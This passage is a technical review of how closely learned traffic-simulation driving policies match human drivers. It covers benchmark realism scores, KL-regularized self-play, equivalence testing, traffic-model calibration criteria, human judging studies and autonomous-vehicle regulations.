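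A model's gains on its own training reward are weak evidence that it drives more like people, so it helps to check a measure outside the reward, such as minADE. RLFTSim's minADE rose slightly, from 1.302 to 1.315 m, with standard errors of about 0.004 m. SMART-R1's minADE was slightly lower than its supervised counterpart's on the test set (1.289 m against 1.307 m), but slightly higher in a comparison on 2% of the validation set. Neither model shows a clear improvement outside the realism score.

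### The leading scores

The highest published scores from 2026 are about 0.786. RLFTSim reports 0.7867, but its comparison gives every model a perfect likelihood for red-light violations, which adds about 0.001, so the table uses an adjusted figure. For scale, the table also includes results from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), scored under the 2025 rules.

| Model | Realism score, 2025 rules |
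|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.399 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 |
| SMART | 0.7814 |
| SMART with closed-loop supervised training | 0.7846 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| RLFTSim | about 0.7857 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |

The realism scores of the five leading models differ by at most 0.0044. A change of less than two percentage points in the average likelihood for collisions would shift a score by that much, and Cornelisse found collision labels on 4.2% of logged trajectories. Small differences at the top may therefore reflect how well each model predicts labelling errors. Differences as small as the 0.0006 between SMART-R1 and TrajTok can also be due to chance.

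Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate, so the similar scores don't mean that simulation is nearly solved. Cornelisse notes that the average score can also hide large differences between models in individual scenes. She recommends dividing each score by the score a copy of the log would get on the same scenes, so that readers can tell how much room for improvement is left.

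### What the benchmark claims to measure

The main defence of the benchmark is that it is meant to measure realism, not to identify good drivers. Waymo describes the task as distribution matching, and by that standard a policy that never makes mistakes is unrealistic and should score lower. Cornelisse accepts that this is the stated aim but says she is mainly interested in policies that drive the car.

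This answers the complaint that the score punishes superhuman driving, but two of the problems remain. Labelling errors are not part of real driving, so reproducing them doesn't make a simulator more realistic. And because the benchmark averages plain likelihoods, a policy that leaves out rare events altogether can get the highest score, even though it matches the real distribution poorly. Cornelisse adds that people who build traffic simulators need to find and fix faults, which is harder when one number mixes ordinary driving with crashes. She would treat collisions and road departures as separate requirements and test timing, yielding and gap acceptance directly.

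Waymo's 2024 changes to the collision and road-departure checks helped a little by dealing with some false events. Wang and colleagues write that the organisers had recognised that the scoring penalises safer policies and planned to change it in 2025. Neither of the two changes Waymo lists for that year addresses this problem, and collisions and road departures still have the same weight.

Fauth proposes correcting the data instead. He would remove scenes with labelled collisions, or at least the road users involved, and count stationary cars close to the road edge as off the road. The secret test logs, which only Waymo can change, would need the same corrections. Otherwise, models would still score higher by reproducing the errors.

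## How close are the policy's decisions to those of a human reference policy?

Paths and histograms show the combined effect of many decisions. Researchers can also compare the decisions themselves, with a reference policy, τ, standing in for human drivers. The simplest choice is a behavioural clone trained on the log. In a situation *o*, the reference and the trained policy π each give every action *a* a probability, and the KL divergence from reference to policy is

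KL(τ‖π) = Σₐ τ(*a* | *o*) ln(τ(*a* | *o*) / π(*a* | *o*))

Averaging this over many situations gives one number for the policy. It doesn't penalise a policy for turning left where the recorded driver turned right, as long as the reference gives each turn the same probability as the policy does.

### Three actions at a crossing

The table shows how often the reference and two policies would brake, hold their speed or accelerate when a pedestrian is standing near a crossing.

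| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate | KL, reference to policy | KL, policy to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 nats | 0.62 nats |
| Reckless policy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 nats | 0.78 nats |

The two directions of the divergence rank the policies in opposite orders. The reference-to-policy divergence is high when a policy rarely does what human drivers often do. The cautious policy does badly because it rarely holds its speed. The reckless policy's acceleration adds little to its divergence, since the reference hardly ever accelerates there. Its divergence comes only from braking and holding speed less often than the reference does.

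The policy-to-reference divergence is high when a policy often does things that people rarely do. Acceleration alone adds 1.02 nats to the reckless policy's total, and the other two actions bring it down to 0.78. This divergence ranks the reckless policy as worse than the cautious one, which is the more sensible ranking for a car that will meet real pedestrians. Someone building a traffic simulator might still worry more about the cautious policy, because it has lost nearly half of the reference's behaviour.

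### The idea's origin in games

In earlier work on games, programs that imitated human players were often weaker than the people they copied, while programs trained by self-play were very strong but made moves that people found hard to understand. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches in chess, Go, Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy (played without messages). Their program searched for good moves, with a penalty for straying from an "anchor policy" trained on human games.

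In chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible continuations and spends more time on moves that look good or that a prior model rates as likely. If Q(*a*) is the estimated value of a move, this search approximately chooses π to maximise

Σₐ π(*a*) Q(*a*) − λ KL(τ‖π)

where τ is the prior and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary tree search therefore already contains a KL penalty, and using a model of human moves as the prior makes the search stay close to human play. For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues wrote the penalty out explicitly and used the opposite direction, from policy to anchor.

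In chess, a moderate penalty made the program both stronger and better at predicting human moves. For players rated 1900–1999, the imitation model alone picked the human's move 53.2% of the time. Adding search raised this to 54.3%, but with the weakest penalty it fell to 52.4%. Accuracy in predicting professional Go moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the program beat the imitation model in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better. A model that plans can resemble good players more closely because they also plan ahead.

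Games are a better test of this idea than driving. Jacob and colleagues could check their predictions against real moves, and winning at chess is clearly defined. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that they lack the true reward for driving, and that a KL penalty may not make up for what their simple reward leaves out.

### Human-regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the penalty to self-play driving. They trained a reference on 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes of driving in total. They then trained a policy from scratch with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update. Human-regularized PPO minimises

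(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × average KL(τ‖π)

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary self-play, and setting it to 1 would make the policy only copy the reference. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed vehicles that crashed or left the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2 and got the best overall results with 0.06.

At each step, the policy chooses one of 651 actions, which combine 21 accelerations with 31 steering angles. Neighbouring accelerations differ by 0.4 m/s² and neighbouring angles by about one degree. The KL divergence treats all 651 as unrelated labels, so shifting some probability to slightly harder braking can increase the divergence as much as shifting it to a swerve.

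With the penalty weight λ at 0.06, the goal-conditioned displacement error fell from 1.32 to 0.54, and the share of vehicles reaching their goals fell by about one percentage point. These errors are probably not in metres. The printed formula takes the square root of the summed squared distances and then divides by the number of steps, so a constant gap of 5 m over 80 steps would give an error of 0.56. The speed errors support this reading. Without the penalty, vehicle speeds differed from human speeds by 5.07 m/s on average, which would normally put vehicles more than 1.32 m out of place within a second. The penalty cut that speed error to 1.82 m/s.

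The next table shows the share of vehicles that collided. In log replay, the policy drove one randomly chosen vehicle.

| Policy | Self-play, training scenes | Self-play, new scenes | Log replay, training scenes | Log replay, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (behavioural clone) | 14.0% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| PPO without penalty | 4.0% | 8.9% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Human-regularized PPO | 3.0% | 6.4% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

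The penalty made the most difference in log replay, where it roughly halved collisions. Without it, a policy trained in self-play (driving among copies of itself) collided with recorded traffic about a quarter of the time. The gap was wider for vehicles whose recorded paths crossed another vehicle's. In those cases, the unpenalised policy collided 40–65% of the time on the training scenes, while the penalised policy's collision rate stayed within about 5–8 percentage points of its self-play rate. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also watched 50 scenes and found that the penalised policy kept more distance from other vehicles.

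On new scenes in log replay, the penalised policy collided as often as its reference but reached 76% of its goals, compared with 44% for the reference. Its small advantage over plain PPO in self-play is less certain, because the table comes from one training run of each method. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, the penalised policy collided more often on average than plain PPO (5.0% against 3.3%).

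They also tracked the KL divergence from the reference policy during training. Both policies earned similar rewards, but the unpenalised policy's divergence kept growing while the penalised policy's stayed small. Because the penalty directly limits this divergence, the log-replay collision results are better evidence in the penalised policy's favour.

### A traffic model as the reference

A clone trained on 30 minutes of driving is a crude model of human drivers. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a version of the traffic model SMART trained by closed-loop supervision. At each step, this reference gives every vehicle its own probabilities over 200 movements, each lasting a fifth of a second. The trained policy chooses from the same 200, so the researchers can calculate the divergence between the two policies exactly.

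They used the reference in two ways, adding a reward for each action that the reference finds likely and penalising the policy-to-reference divergence:

reward = task reward + α ln τ(*a*)

objective = PPO objective − β KL(π‖τ)

The two terms have different effects. The average of ln τ(*a*) over the policy's actions equals −KL(π‖τ) − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the policy's choices. Rewarding likelihood therefore also rewards predictability. At the crossing, a policy that always braked would receive −0.69 on average, slightly more than the −0.74 for one that matched the reference exactly.

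The experimental results are consistent with the algebra. With only the task reward, the policy had a realism score of 0.70 on the Waymo benchmark's measure and a minADE of 14.4 m. Adding the likelihood reward to the goal reward gave 0.69 and 21.1 m, whereas adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73 and 4.1 m. When Chang and colleagues kept the KL penalty but dropped the reward for reaching a destination, realism rose slightly, to 0.74.

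In the main comparison, *SPACeR* scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.716 for human-regularized PPO and 0.710 for plain self-play. The reference policy scored higher, at 0.766, but had about 50 times as many parameters and simulated about a tenth as many scenes per second.

Chang and colleagues credit the strong reference for the improvement over human-regularized PPO, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they used a much smaller reference that scored only 0.636, the resulting policy still scored 0.732. The direction of the penalty and the reference's wider view of the scene could also explain part of the improvement.

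The divergence is harder to interpret because the reference receives the whole scene and everyone's past movements, while the policy receives only its surroundings within 50 m and no history. If the reference brakes because of a queue 80 m ahead, the policy can't match it reliably. Some of the divergence therefore comes from missing information, even if the policy responds to what it can observe as a human would.

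### What imitation methods minimise

Imitation methods, including behavioural cloning, also minimise divergences, though often without calculating them. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the policy's situations and actions from those of humans, and rewards the policy when the classifier labels its behaviour as human. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known version, minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence if the classifier is optimal.

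| Method | Divergence | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | KL, human to policy | Actions, in situations people reached |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | Situations and actions together |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) | KL, policy to human | Situations and actions together |
| Human-regularized PPO | KL, reference to policy | Actions, in situations the policy reaches |
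| *SPACeR* | KL, policy to reference | Actions, in situations the policy reaches |

GAIL and AIRL often outperform cloning when there are few demonstrations, possibly because they use different divergences or because they compare situations as well as actions (see the table). To separate these explanations, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, built an adversarial method that kept cloning's human-to-policy direction. They concluded from simulated control tasks that matching the situations accounts for most of the advantage. If this carries over to driving, keeping a car in the kinds of situations people get into may matter more than the direction of the divergence.

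The direction of the divergence matters more when a policy can't represent all the human choices. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke et al., 2019) describes drivers who pass a tree on the left or the right equally often, and a policy whose steering must follow a single bell curve of fixed width. Minimising the human-to-policy divergence centres the curve between the two routes, so the car often hits the tree. Minimising the policy-to-human divergence tends to place the curve on one side instead. A policy with 651 separate probabilities can avoid this problem by assigning probability to both sides.

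### Adding up the steps

A small difference at each step can become a large one over a whole drive. Suppose the reference is equally likely to brake or not, and the policy brakes 57% of the time. The divergence is about 0.01 nats in either direction. Ke and colleagues show that the policy-to-human divergence between whole drives is the number of steps *T* times the average divergence per step:

KL(policy's drives‖human drives) = *T* × average KL(π‖human)

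The average covers the situations that the policy reaches. At 0.01 nats per step, one driver's total over an eight-second scene of 80 steps is 0.8 nats, so a typical drive by the policy is about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as probable under the policy as under human driving. For ten such drivers choosing independently at each step, the scene's total would be 8 nats.

The number of steps also affects comparisons between papers. *SPACeR* makes five decisions a second, so 0.01 nats per step would add up to 0.4 nats over eight seconds. Human-regularized PPO makes ten, so the same amount per step would add up to 0.8 nats, but that total isn't a divergence between whole drives.

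The divergences at each decision sum to the KL divergence between whole drives only if they are averaged over the right situations. A policy-to-human divergence must be averaged over situations that the policy reaches, and a human-to-policy divergence over situations that people reach. Human-regularized PPO averages a reference-to-policy divergence over situations that the policy reaches, so its penalty is not the KL divergence between whole drives in either direction.

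For example, suppose people choose the left and right lanes equally often, but a policy chooses the right lane only 1% of the time. The human-to-policy divergence for the lane choice is 1.61 nats. Suppose the policy then drives exactly like people in the left lane but diverges from them by a total of 2 nats in the right lane. Averaged over whole human drives, the total divergence is 1.61 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.61 nats. Averaged over the situations the policy itself reaches, it is only 1.61 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.63 nats, because the policy rarely enters the right lane.

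For this mixture, Ke and colleagues give an upper limit on the total variation between whole drives: the number of steps, *T*, times the square root of the average divergence. With 80 steps and an average divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is 8, which is too large to be useful because total variation can't exceed 1.

Applying the penalty in situations the policy itself reaches can pull the car back towards human driving when it drifts away from anything in the log. But the reference policy learned only from the recorded situations, so it has to extrapolate where the correction is most needed.

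### When the reference is wrong

A small divergence from the reference policy is evidence that a policy is close to people only if the reference is close to them too. Suppose people brake 99% of the time in some situation, but the reference brakes only 90% of the time. A policy that matched people exactly would have a reference-to-policy divergence of 0.14 nats, while one that copied the reference's mistake would have a divergence of zero.

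Real reference policies can be much further from human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues, in their later work on self-play with a human penalty, trained one reference on 30 minutes of driving and another on 30 hours. On recordings kept out of training, the average of −ln τ for the recorded action was 5.27 for the 30-minute reference and 1.27 for the 30-hour one. Human unpredictability contributes equally to both figures, so the 30-minute reference was 4 nats further from human drivers. Yet policies trained with the two references had almost the same at-fault collision rates in log replay, 0.7% and 0.8%.

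A poor reference policy can still be useful in training, because the task reward can offset its worst errors. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's study, 12% of randomly chosen vehicles went off the road when replaying the inferred human actions, mainly because of errors in inferring and rounding those actions. Human-regularized PPO went off the road only 3.5% of the time in self-play on the training scenes. It still learned some of the reference's errors, since off-road driving increased with λ. When researchers use the divergence to measure how human a policy is, no reward offsets the reference's errors, so they all affect the result.

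An overconfident reference causes another problem. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's reference had an average entropy of 0.10 nats in situations from its training data and about 0.26 elsewhere, out of a maximum of 6.48. Some certainty is justified, because most drivers don't change what they're doing within a tenth of a second. But if the reference puts nearly all its probability on one action *a* where people would differ, KL(τ‖π) is roughly −ln π(*a*). The measure then penalises reasonable alternatives, much as comparison with a single recorded path does.

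It also matters whether the reference policy learned from human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues say that expert human drivers controlled the Waymo recording cars, but Zhang and colleagues think the dataset mostly reflects autonomous-driving software.

A reference policy trained on human driving in one place can be wrong for another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tested a policy cloned from drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, on streets in Boston, where it keeps right. In one scene, the cloned policy drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on. Self-play on Boston maps, with a penalty for departing from the Singapore policy, taught the cars to keep right and cut the overall failure rate from 63% to 14%. Keeping right improved their driving in Boston, but it was still penalized as a departure from human driving.

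## How is it decided that a policy is close enough?

There is no agreed fidelity threshold for learned multi-agent policies, meaning a value of some measure at which people accept a policy as close enough to human driving for a stated use. Cornelisse writes that there is no clear notion of "human-like enough". Rahmani and colleagues find that researchers don't agree on what "realistic simulation" means. It could mean matching the statistics of real traffic, reacting believably to whatever the tested vehicle does, or reproducing the recorded driving or the mental processes behind it. A policy can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

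The closest thing to a shared threshold is the 2 m limit used in motion forecasting on the Waymo dataset. A forecast counts as a miss if none of its candidate paths ends within 2 m of the road user's recorded position. The limit applies to each forecast separately, so it doesn't determine how many misses are acceptable. It also has the usual weakness of path error.

### Between a random policy and a copied log

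One way to interpret a score is to place it between the worst and best results that a policy could plausibly get. Dividing by the score of copied logs, as Cornelisse proposes, sets only the top of that range. On her clean scenes, the random policy's 0.454 would still be 55% of the copied logs' 0.820. Subtracting the random policy's score as a floor puts it at zero:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

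Ahmadi and colleagues measured a ceiling and a learned model on the same scenes. Copied logs, the ceiling, scored 0.8293. SMART-tiny, the small version of SMART that they later fine-tuned, scored 0.7769, or 94% of the ceiling. A version trained for one pass through the data instead of 32 scored 0.7507, or 91%. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report a floor. Using Cornelisse's floor of 0.454 would give normalised scores of 86% and 79%, but that floor comes from different scenes and a different implementation of the score.

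The average also doesn't show where a policy falls short. SMART-tiny reached 94% of the ceiling on interaction features and 95% on map features, but only 88% on speed, acceleration and turning.

Exactly reproducing the recorded log is an unreasonable target, because even a perfect model of human drivers would fall short of it by an unknown amount.

A working rule-based simulator is a more useful minimum standard than random driving. SUMO is a widely used traffic simulator whose vehicles use hand-written rules to follow other cars and change lanes. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) converted Waymo's scenes into SUMO's format and ran the benchmark on them. SUMO scored 0.653 with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the best learned models have up to ten million. Scores from different years aren't exactly comparable, but there is little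 reason to use a learned policy for eight-second simulations if it can't clearly beat 0.653.

SUMO does better than the learned simulators in longer simulations. In 60-second runs, Liang found that errors in the learned simulators built up until vehicles left the road, collided or drove in the wrong lanes, while SUMO's rates of collision and road departure stayed low. Rahmani and colleagues want a way to determine when a learned model can replace a calibrated rule-based one. Liang's results suggest that this depends on how long the simulation runs, so a threshold set for eight-second runs doesn't apply to 60-second ones.

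### Testing for a difference or for equivalence

Researchers usually use a significance test to check whether two groups differ. They assume that the policy and human drivers are identical in some respect, such as their average time gap, and reject that assumption if chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. No policy is identical to people, so every policy fails the test given enough data, though almost any policy passes when there is very little.

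Driving datasets are large enough for statistical tests to detect very small differences between models. Ahmadi and colleagues compared models on 44,097 scenes, pairing the scores by scene to remove the variation between easy and hard scenes. They found a significant difference between average realism scores of 0.7804 and 0.7801, even at a strict significance level of 0.001. That difference may well be real, but it would matter little to anyone choosing a simulator.

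An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the groups differ by at least a stated margin ε, and the data have to show otherwise:

- significance test: assume that the difference is 0
- equivalence test: assume that the difference is at least ε in either direction

*Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) stresses that researchers must fix the margin before collecting data. With the margin fixed, a larger sample makes it easier for a good policy to pass.

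The tester can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accept the policy if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. This keeps the chance of accepting a policy whose true difference is outside this range to at most about 5%.

Suppose human drivers leave an average gap of 1.50 seconds to the car in front, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, and a policy leaves 1.52 seconds with the same spread. The tester has decided to accept any difference of less than 0.1 seconds. The table assumes that the difference measured in each sample equals the true difference of 0.02 seconds.

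| Drivers in each group | 90% interval for the difference | Significance test at 5% | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.12 to 0.16 s | No difference found | Equivalence not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.02 to 0.06 s | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.03 s | Different | Equivalent |

The significance test becomes more likely to reject this policy as the sample grows, even though the policy hasn't changed. It also passes policies too easily when the sample is small. With ten drivers in each group, it would fail about four times in five to detect that a policy's gaps were 0.3 seconds too short.

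*Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018) applies an equivalence test to devices that count public transport passengers. It distinguishes the user's risk of accepting an inaccurate device from the manufacturer's risk of having an accurate one rejected. For a driving policy, a significance test at the 5% level limits the developer's risk of having a good policy rejected, while an equivalence test at the same level limits the user's risk of accepting a policy that isn't close enough to human driving.

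Two distributions can have the same average and still differ, so a tester would need a margin for each feature that matters, and perhaps for a distance between whole distributions. The test doesn't determine these margins, so someone has to choose them. A margin of 0.1 seconds is easier to defend than one of 0.02 nats, because people can judge what a tenth of a second means on the road.

### How much human traffic varies

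People don't drive exactly like one another, so the difference between two groups of humans is a natural candidate for the margin. The simplest way to measure it is to split the human data randomly into two halves and compute the divergence between them. The policy passes if its divergence from one half is no greater than the divergence between the two halves.

Random halves bring back the problem with significance tests, though. With *k* bins and *n* drivers in each half, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the halves is roughly

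(*k* − 1) / (4*n*)

With three speed bins, this limit falls from 0.005 nats for 100 drivers in each half to 0.000005 nats for 100,000. Suppose 70% of human drivers are slow, 25% medium and 5% fast, while the policy's shares are 69%, 26% and 5%. The divergence is about 0.00007 nats, more than ten times the limit from the larger sample, so the policy would fail because two of its shares differ from the human ones by one percentage point.

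Dividing the data by day or by place avoids this, because real differences between Monday's traffic and Tuesday's don't vanish as the sample grows. The limit then depends on which groups are chosen, and would be stricter for two comparable weekdays at one junction than for two cities with different driving habits.

Traffic engineers use limits of this kind when they calibrate a simulation of a road network. TxDOT's *Calibration*, from the Texas Department of Transportation, describes two generations of criteria from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The 2004 criteria rely partly on the GEH statistic, which compares simulated traffic volumes with counts from the road. If *m* is the simulated volume and *c* the counted one, in vehicles per hour, then

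GEH = √(2(*m* − *c*)² / (*m* + *c*))

The GEH formula allows a larger percentage error on quiet roads. With a limit of 5, a simulation can exceed a count of 1,000 vehicles an hour by about 16%, but a count of 100 by about 57%. TxDOT requires a GEH below 3 on all segments of state roads and below 5 on at least 85% of local segments. The total flow over all segments must also be within 5% of the count.

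Those numbers have less authority than they might seem to. According to the FHWA, readers of its earlier guidelines mistook illustrative examples for official guidance. Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, wrote an update that derives the limits from observed traffic instead. Engineers group days with similar travel conditions, choose one as representative and measure how much the others vary around it. The simulation must then meet four criteria for each measure, such as the travel time on a route:

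- 95% of simulated values fall within a band about two standard deviations either side of the representative day.
- 66% fall within one standard deviation, and so do the values at two separate critical times.
- The average size of the error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the others.
- The simulation doesn't run consistently too high or too low by more than a set amount.

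For example, if travel times on the other days differ from the representative day by 40 seconds on average, the simulation is allowed an average error of up to 40 seconds. Collecting data from more days makes the estimate of that limit more precise but doesn't shrink the limit towards zero.

TxDOT requires the 2019 criteria for projects that need FHWA approval and still allows the 2004 criteria for some other projects. In August 2026, the contents page of the FHWA (2004) guidelines still directed readers to the 2019 update.

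Both sets of criteria concern how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic, and neither is a safety standard. They are based on volumes, speeds, queues and travel times, and many combinations of individual behaviour could produce the same values. For example, simulated cars could match human traffic in volume and travel time while cutting in far too close to one another.

The same method could work for individual driving behaviour if researchers had recordings of one place on several comparable days. Waymo's short, scattered scenes don't suit it, but the pNEUMA dataset, which Rahmani and colleagues list among the public sources, might. Ten drones recorded traffic in the centre of Athens on five days. Researchers could compare gaps, yielding and lane changes between days, then require a policy to come as close to one day as the other days do.

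### Can people tell the difference?

Some researchers instead use driving versions of the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell whether a machine or a person is driving. The policy passes if the judges do no better than guessing.

In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021), 21 people watched videos of merging traffic, some replaying real recordings and others showing simulated drivers. The viewers correctly told real from simulated 55.71% of the time, or in about 117 of 210 judgements. The paper presents this as a sign of reasonably realistic driving. But with so few judgements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 62%, so the viewers may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to spot the simulations. These driver models would not pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points.

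Guessing may also be the wrong standard, because people sometimes mistake a human driver for a machine. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) therefore compares the share of viewers who think a model is human with the share who think a real human driver is. Viewers watched a vehicle cut in and judged whether its driver was human. They could tell at least one model from the human driver, but not a model based on game theory or one with pre-optimised behaviour.

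Passengers' ratings in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022) show why the human baseline matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, where random ratings would average 0.5, the 95% interval for human drivers was 0.38 to 0.55, so the passengers weren't confident that the human drivers were human. They rated the AI driver significantly below 0.5, and it failed the test. The human drivers may have scored no higher than 0.45, so a model with that rating could match them despite falling just short of 0.5.

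Judges learn more from interacting with the other driver than from watching a replayed video, because they can test how that driver responds to them. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) linked two driving simulators. One person drove straight ahead, choosing whether to be aggressive or conservative, while either another person or the model turned left across their path. The first driver then judged whether the other was a person or the model, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that the model's behaviour was already quite close to that of human drivers.

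Human judges can notice an odd manoeuvre that no divergence measure was designed to detect. But they see too few drives to notice that a policy turns left half as often as people do, or to see a crash that happens once in a million kilometres. Passing a test with human judges is evidence about how ordinary encounters look and feel, so it complements a comparison of distributions.

### Does better traffic change the test result?

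A company that simulates traffic to test an autonomous vehicle can ask more directly whether more realistic traffic would change its conclusions. If not, the existing traffic is good enough for that test.

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in nuPlan, a simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They tested 13 planners (the part of an autonomous vehicle that decides where to drive) and a replay of the human drive. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the surrounding cars first, and then SMART did. IDM is a set of rules for following the car ahead, and it ignores vehicles in neighbouring lanes. On the Waymo benchmark, IDM scored 0.62 for realism and SMART scored 0.76.

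nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort and safety, with a score of zero for a drive that includes an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area. The table shows six of the planners. The ordinary scenes are a standard set of 1,090, and the dense ones are ten lane changes with extra cars added. One of the planners is also called IDM, because it drives the tested car by the same rules.

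| Planner | Ordinary scenes, IDM traffic | Ordinary scenes, SMART traffic | Dense lane changes, IDM traffic | Dense lane changes, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93 | 90 | 66 | 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 | 62 | 46 |
| PLUTO | 87 | 84 | 48 | 37 |
| IDM planner | 77 | 77 | 63 | 53 |
| PlanTF | 77 | 72 | 74 | 42 |
| DTPP | 64 | 62 | 73 | 24 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings, but their results for ordinary scenes support only a weak version of that claim. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 planners, only one swapped order when SMART replaced IDM, although some ties also broke. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, moved from a three-way tie for first to a one-point lead. On a separate set of 280 difficult scenes, two pairs swapped, and CaRL was already nine points ahead with IDM traffic.

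The scores changed more than the ranking did, falling by about four points on average in the ordinary scenes. If a tester required a score of 80, six planners would pass among IDM cars but only four among SMART cars. IDM was therefore adequate for ranking these planners in ordinary traffic, but it could mislead a tester who used a fixed pass mark.

A traffic model can be good enough for one test and useless for another in the same simulator. In dense scenes, IDM traffic would have been a poor choice even for ranking planners. PlanTF and DTPP led with IDM traffic, but the IDM planner came first with SMART traffic. Ten scenes are too few for a reliable ranking, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why DTPP's score fell by 49 points and CaRL's by 37 when SMART traffic replaced IDM traffic.

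The experiment shows that conclusions depend on the traffic model. Showing that SMART gives the right ones would require comparing the simulated results with how the same planners perform on real roads. Hagedorn and colleagues also made the runs repeatable by always using SMART's most probable movement, so their traffic lacked the variety of human driving.

Some autonomous vehicles also use an onboard driver model to predict how people will respond to them. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) proposes checking first whether such a model chooses a sensible manoeuvre, and then whether it keeps the safety margins that people accept during that manoeuvre. The paper tested a published model by training it on each of 3,279 human lane changes and then exposing it to the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7%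 of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest, failures basic enough to reject it without a finely tuned threshold.

### What regulators require

Regulators' standards for automated vehicles compare them with human drivers on safety but don't require them to drive like humans. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Manufacturers must show that a vehicle will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both in general and in each safety-relevant scenario.

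The European Union rules address human-likeness indirectly, through their provisions on simulation. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to arrange on a track or a public road, but it can't replace the required physical tests. They must demonstrate that the tools are valid for the scenario concerned and that the results correlate with physical tests. The clause sets no minimum correlation and refers to a separate part of the regulation, which covers the credibility of virtual tools. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left that part unchanged.

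Correlation with physical tests is a good check on simulated brakes, tyres and sensors, but a weaker one on simulated people. A track test with a dummy pedestrian can confirm that the car stops where the simulation predicted, but it can't show whether a real driver behind would have reacted in time. Where the outcome depends on other road users, a manufacturer would need evidence that the simulated road users behave like people. The fidelity measures used in research could provide some of that evidence.

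The first global rules for autonomous vehicles followed in June 2026, when a UN forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News (2026) reported support from the EU, China, Japan, the United States and other large markets, and said the rules should take effect about a month later. They don't apply automatically everywhere. For example, Canada must first write them into its domestic regulations, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

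Under the UN rules, automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, and manufacturers must keep monitoring how the vehicles perform after release. The January draft set the standard as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

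*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of models that could represent a careful and competent driver, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling critical situations with great skill. Such a driver is not the average person in a dataset. Both words are still open to argument, since an overly careful driver holds up traffic, and a real but unskilled driver would be a poor standard for an automated vehicle. Someone who builds a reference driver must therefore choose which human abilities to include, and can't make that choice just by matching the recorded population.

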